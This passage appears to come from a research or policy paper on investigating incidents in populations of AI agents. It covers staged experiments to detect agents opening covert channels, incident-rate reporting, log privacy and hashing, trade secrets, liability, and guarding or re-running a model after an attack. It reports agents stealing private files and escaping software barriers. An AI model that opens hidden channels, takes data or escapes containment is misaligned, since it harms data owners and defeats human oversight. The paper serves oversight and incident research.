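| 4 | A few full populations | Whether the whole sequence happens again |

The first stage may still need a large number of agents. If one agent in 10,000 starts a channel, a laboratory needs about 30,000 separate runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These runs use as much computing as one full population, but they are safer because the agents can't help one another. The observations are also nearly independent.

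Investigators can use the first three stages to predict what a full population will do, and write the prediction down before testing it. If the full population behaves very differently, something important depends on scale. Each full population would process 150 billion tokens at the assumed transcript length, so ten would cost $1.5 million if a million tokens cost $1 on average.

Laboratories should publish their results even when no incident occurs. Suppose five laboratories each run ten populations, and one of the fifty populations produces an attack. If only the laboratory that saw the attack publishes, readers will think the rate is 10%, when the combined results give 2%. A useful report would include the criterion for an incident, the number and size of the populations, how long they ran, and the highest incident rate consistent with the results. Dai and colleagues set a good example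 by registering 59 predictions for their later experiments and reporting the ones that failed along with the 45 that held as written.

### Privacy, secrecy and the danger of the model itself

Detailed logs can contain users' private information. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving the public redacted logs and letting investigators see complete ones, but acknowledge that this doesn't help when a company has promised customers not to store their data. Privacy is a weaker objection to keeping records of internal evaluations, which normally have no customers, but these records can still include other people's data. In July, for example, agents downloaded private files from Hugging Face, and a complete record of what they did would include those stolen files. A laboratory that keeps such files should encrypt them, make sure that stolen credentials no longer work, and limit access to people who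 need the files for the investigation.

Sharif's format protects content differently, by allowing a log to contain hashes in place of inputs and outputs. An investigator who already has a message could then confirm that an agent received it, but could not recover a message that nobody else had kept. Hashes are therefore fine for checking evidence but nearly useless for discovering what agents told one another. They also protect short messages poorly, because someone can hash likely guesses and compare the results.

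Companies also want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI removed the exact size of some agents' budgets and other quantities from METR's report. Outsiders would need these figures to compare agents or calculate rates. As a compromise, a laboratory could publish ratios, such as the share of agents launched on each model, and let investigators read the full manifest on site. If it also publishes a hash of the manifest before each run, investigators can confirm that nobody has edited the manifest since.

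Some companies may worry that their records will help people sue them. Ezell and colleagues say that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents. Voluntary commitments may not overcome this, because the company with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to record little. A legal duty to keep manifests and transcripts would remove the advantage of recording little.

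The most serious objection is that a model involved in an attack is dangerous to keep and more dangerous to run. Someone could steal its weights, and a re-run could lead to another escape. The records are risky too, since they contain working attack methods and a future model could learn the same conduct if they ended up in its training data.

The risks of storing the weights seem manageable. A leading laboratory already guards the weights of other powerful models, so one more encrypted copy, kept offline and requiring two people to unlock it, adds fairly little danger. Deleting the weights would permanently prevent anyone from testing explanations of what the model did. Running the model again needs a stronger justification. Investigators should first try to answer their question from the records, then with a less capable model, and then with a single copy of the original. They should restart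 a whole population only if the answer would change a decision about safety, and only on machines with no physical connection to the internet, because software barriers had already failed in July.
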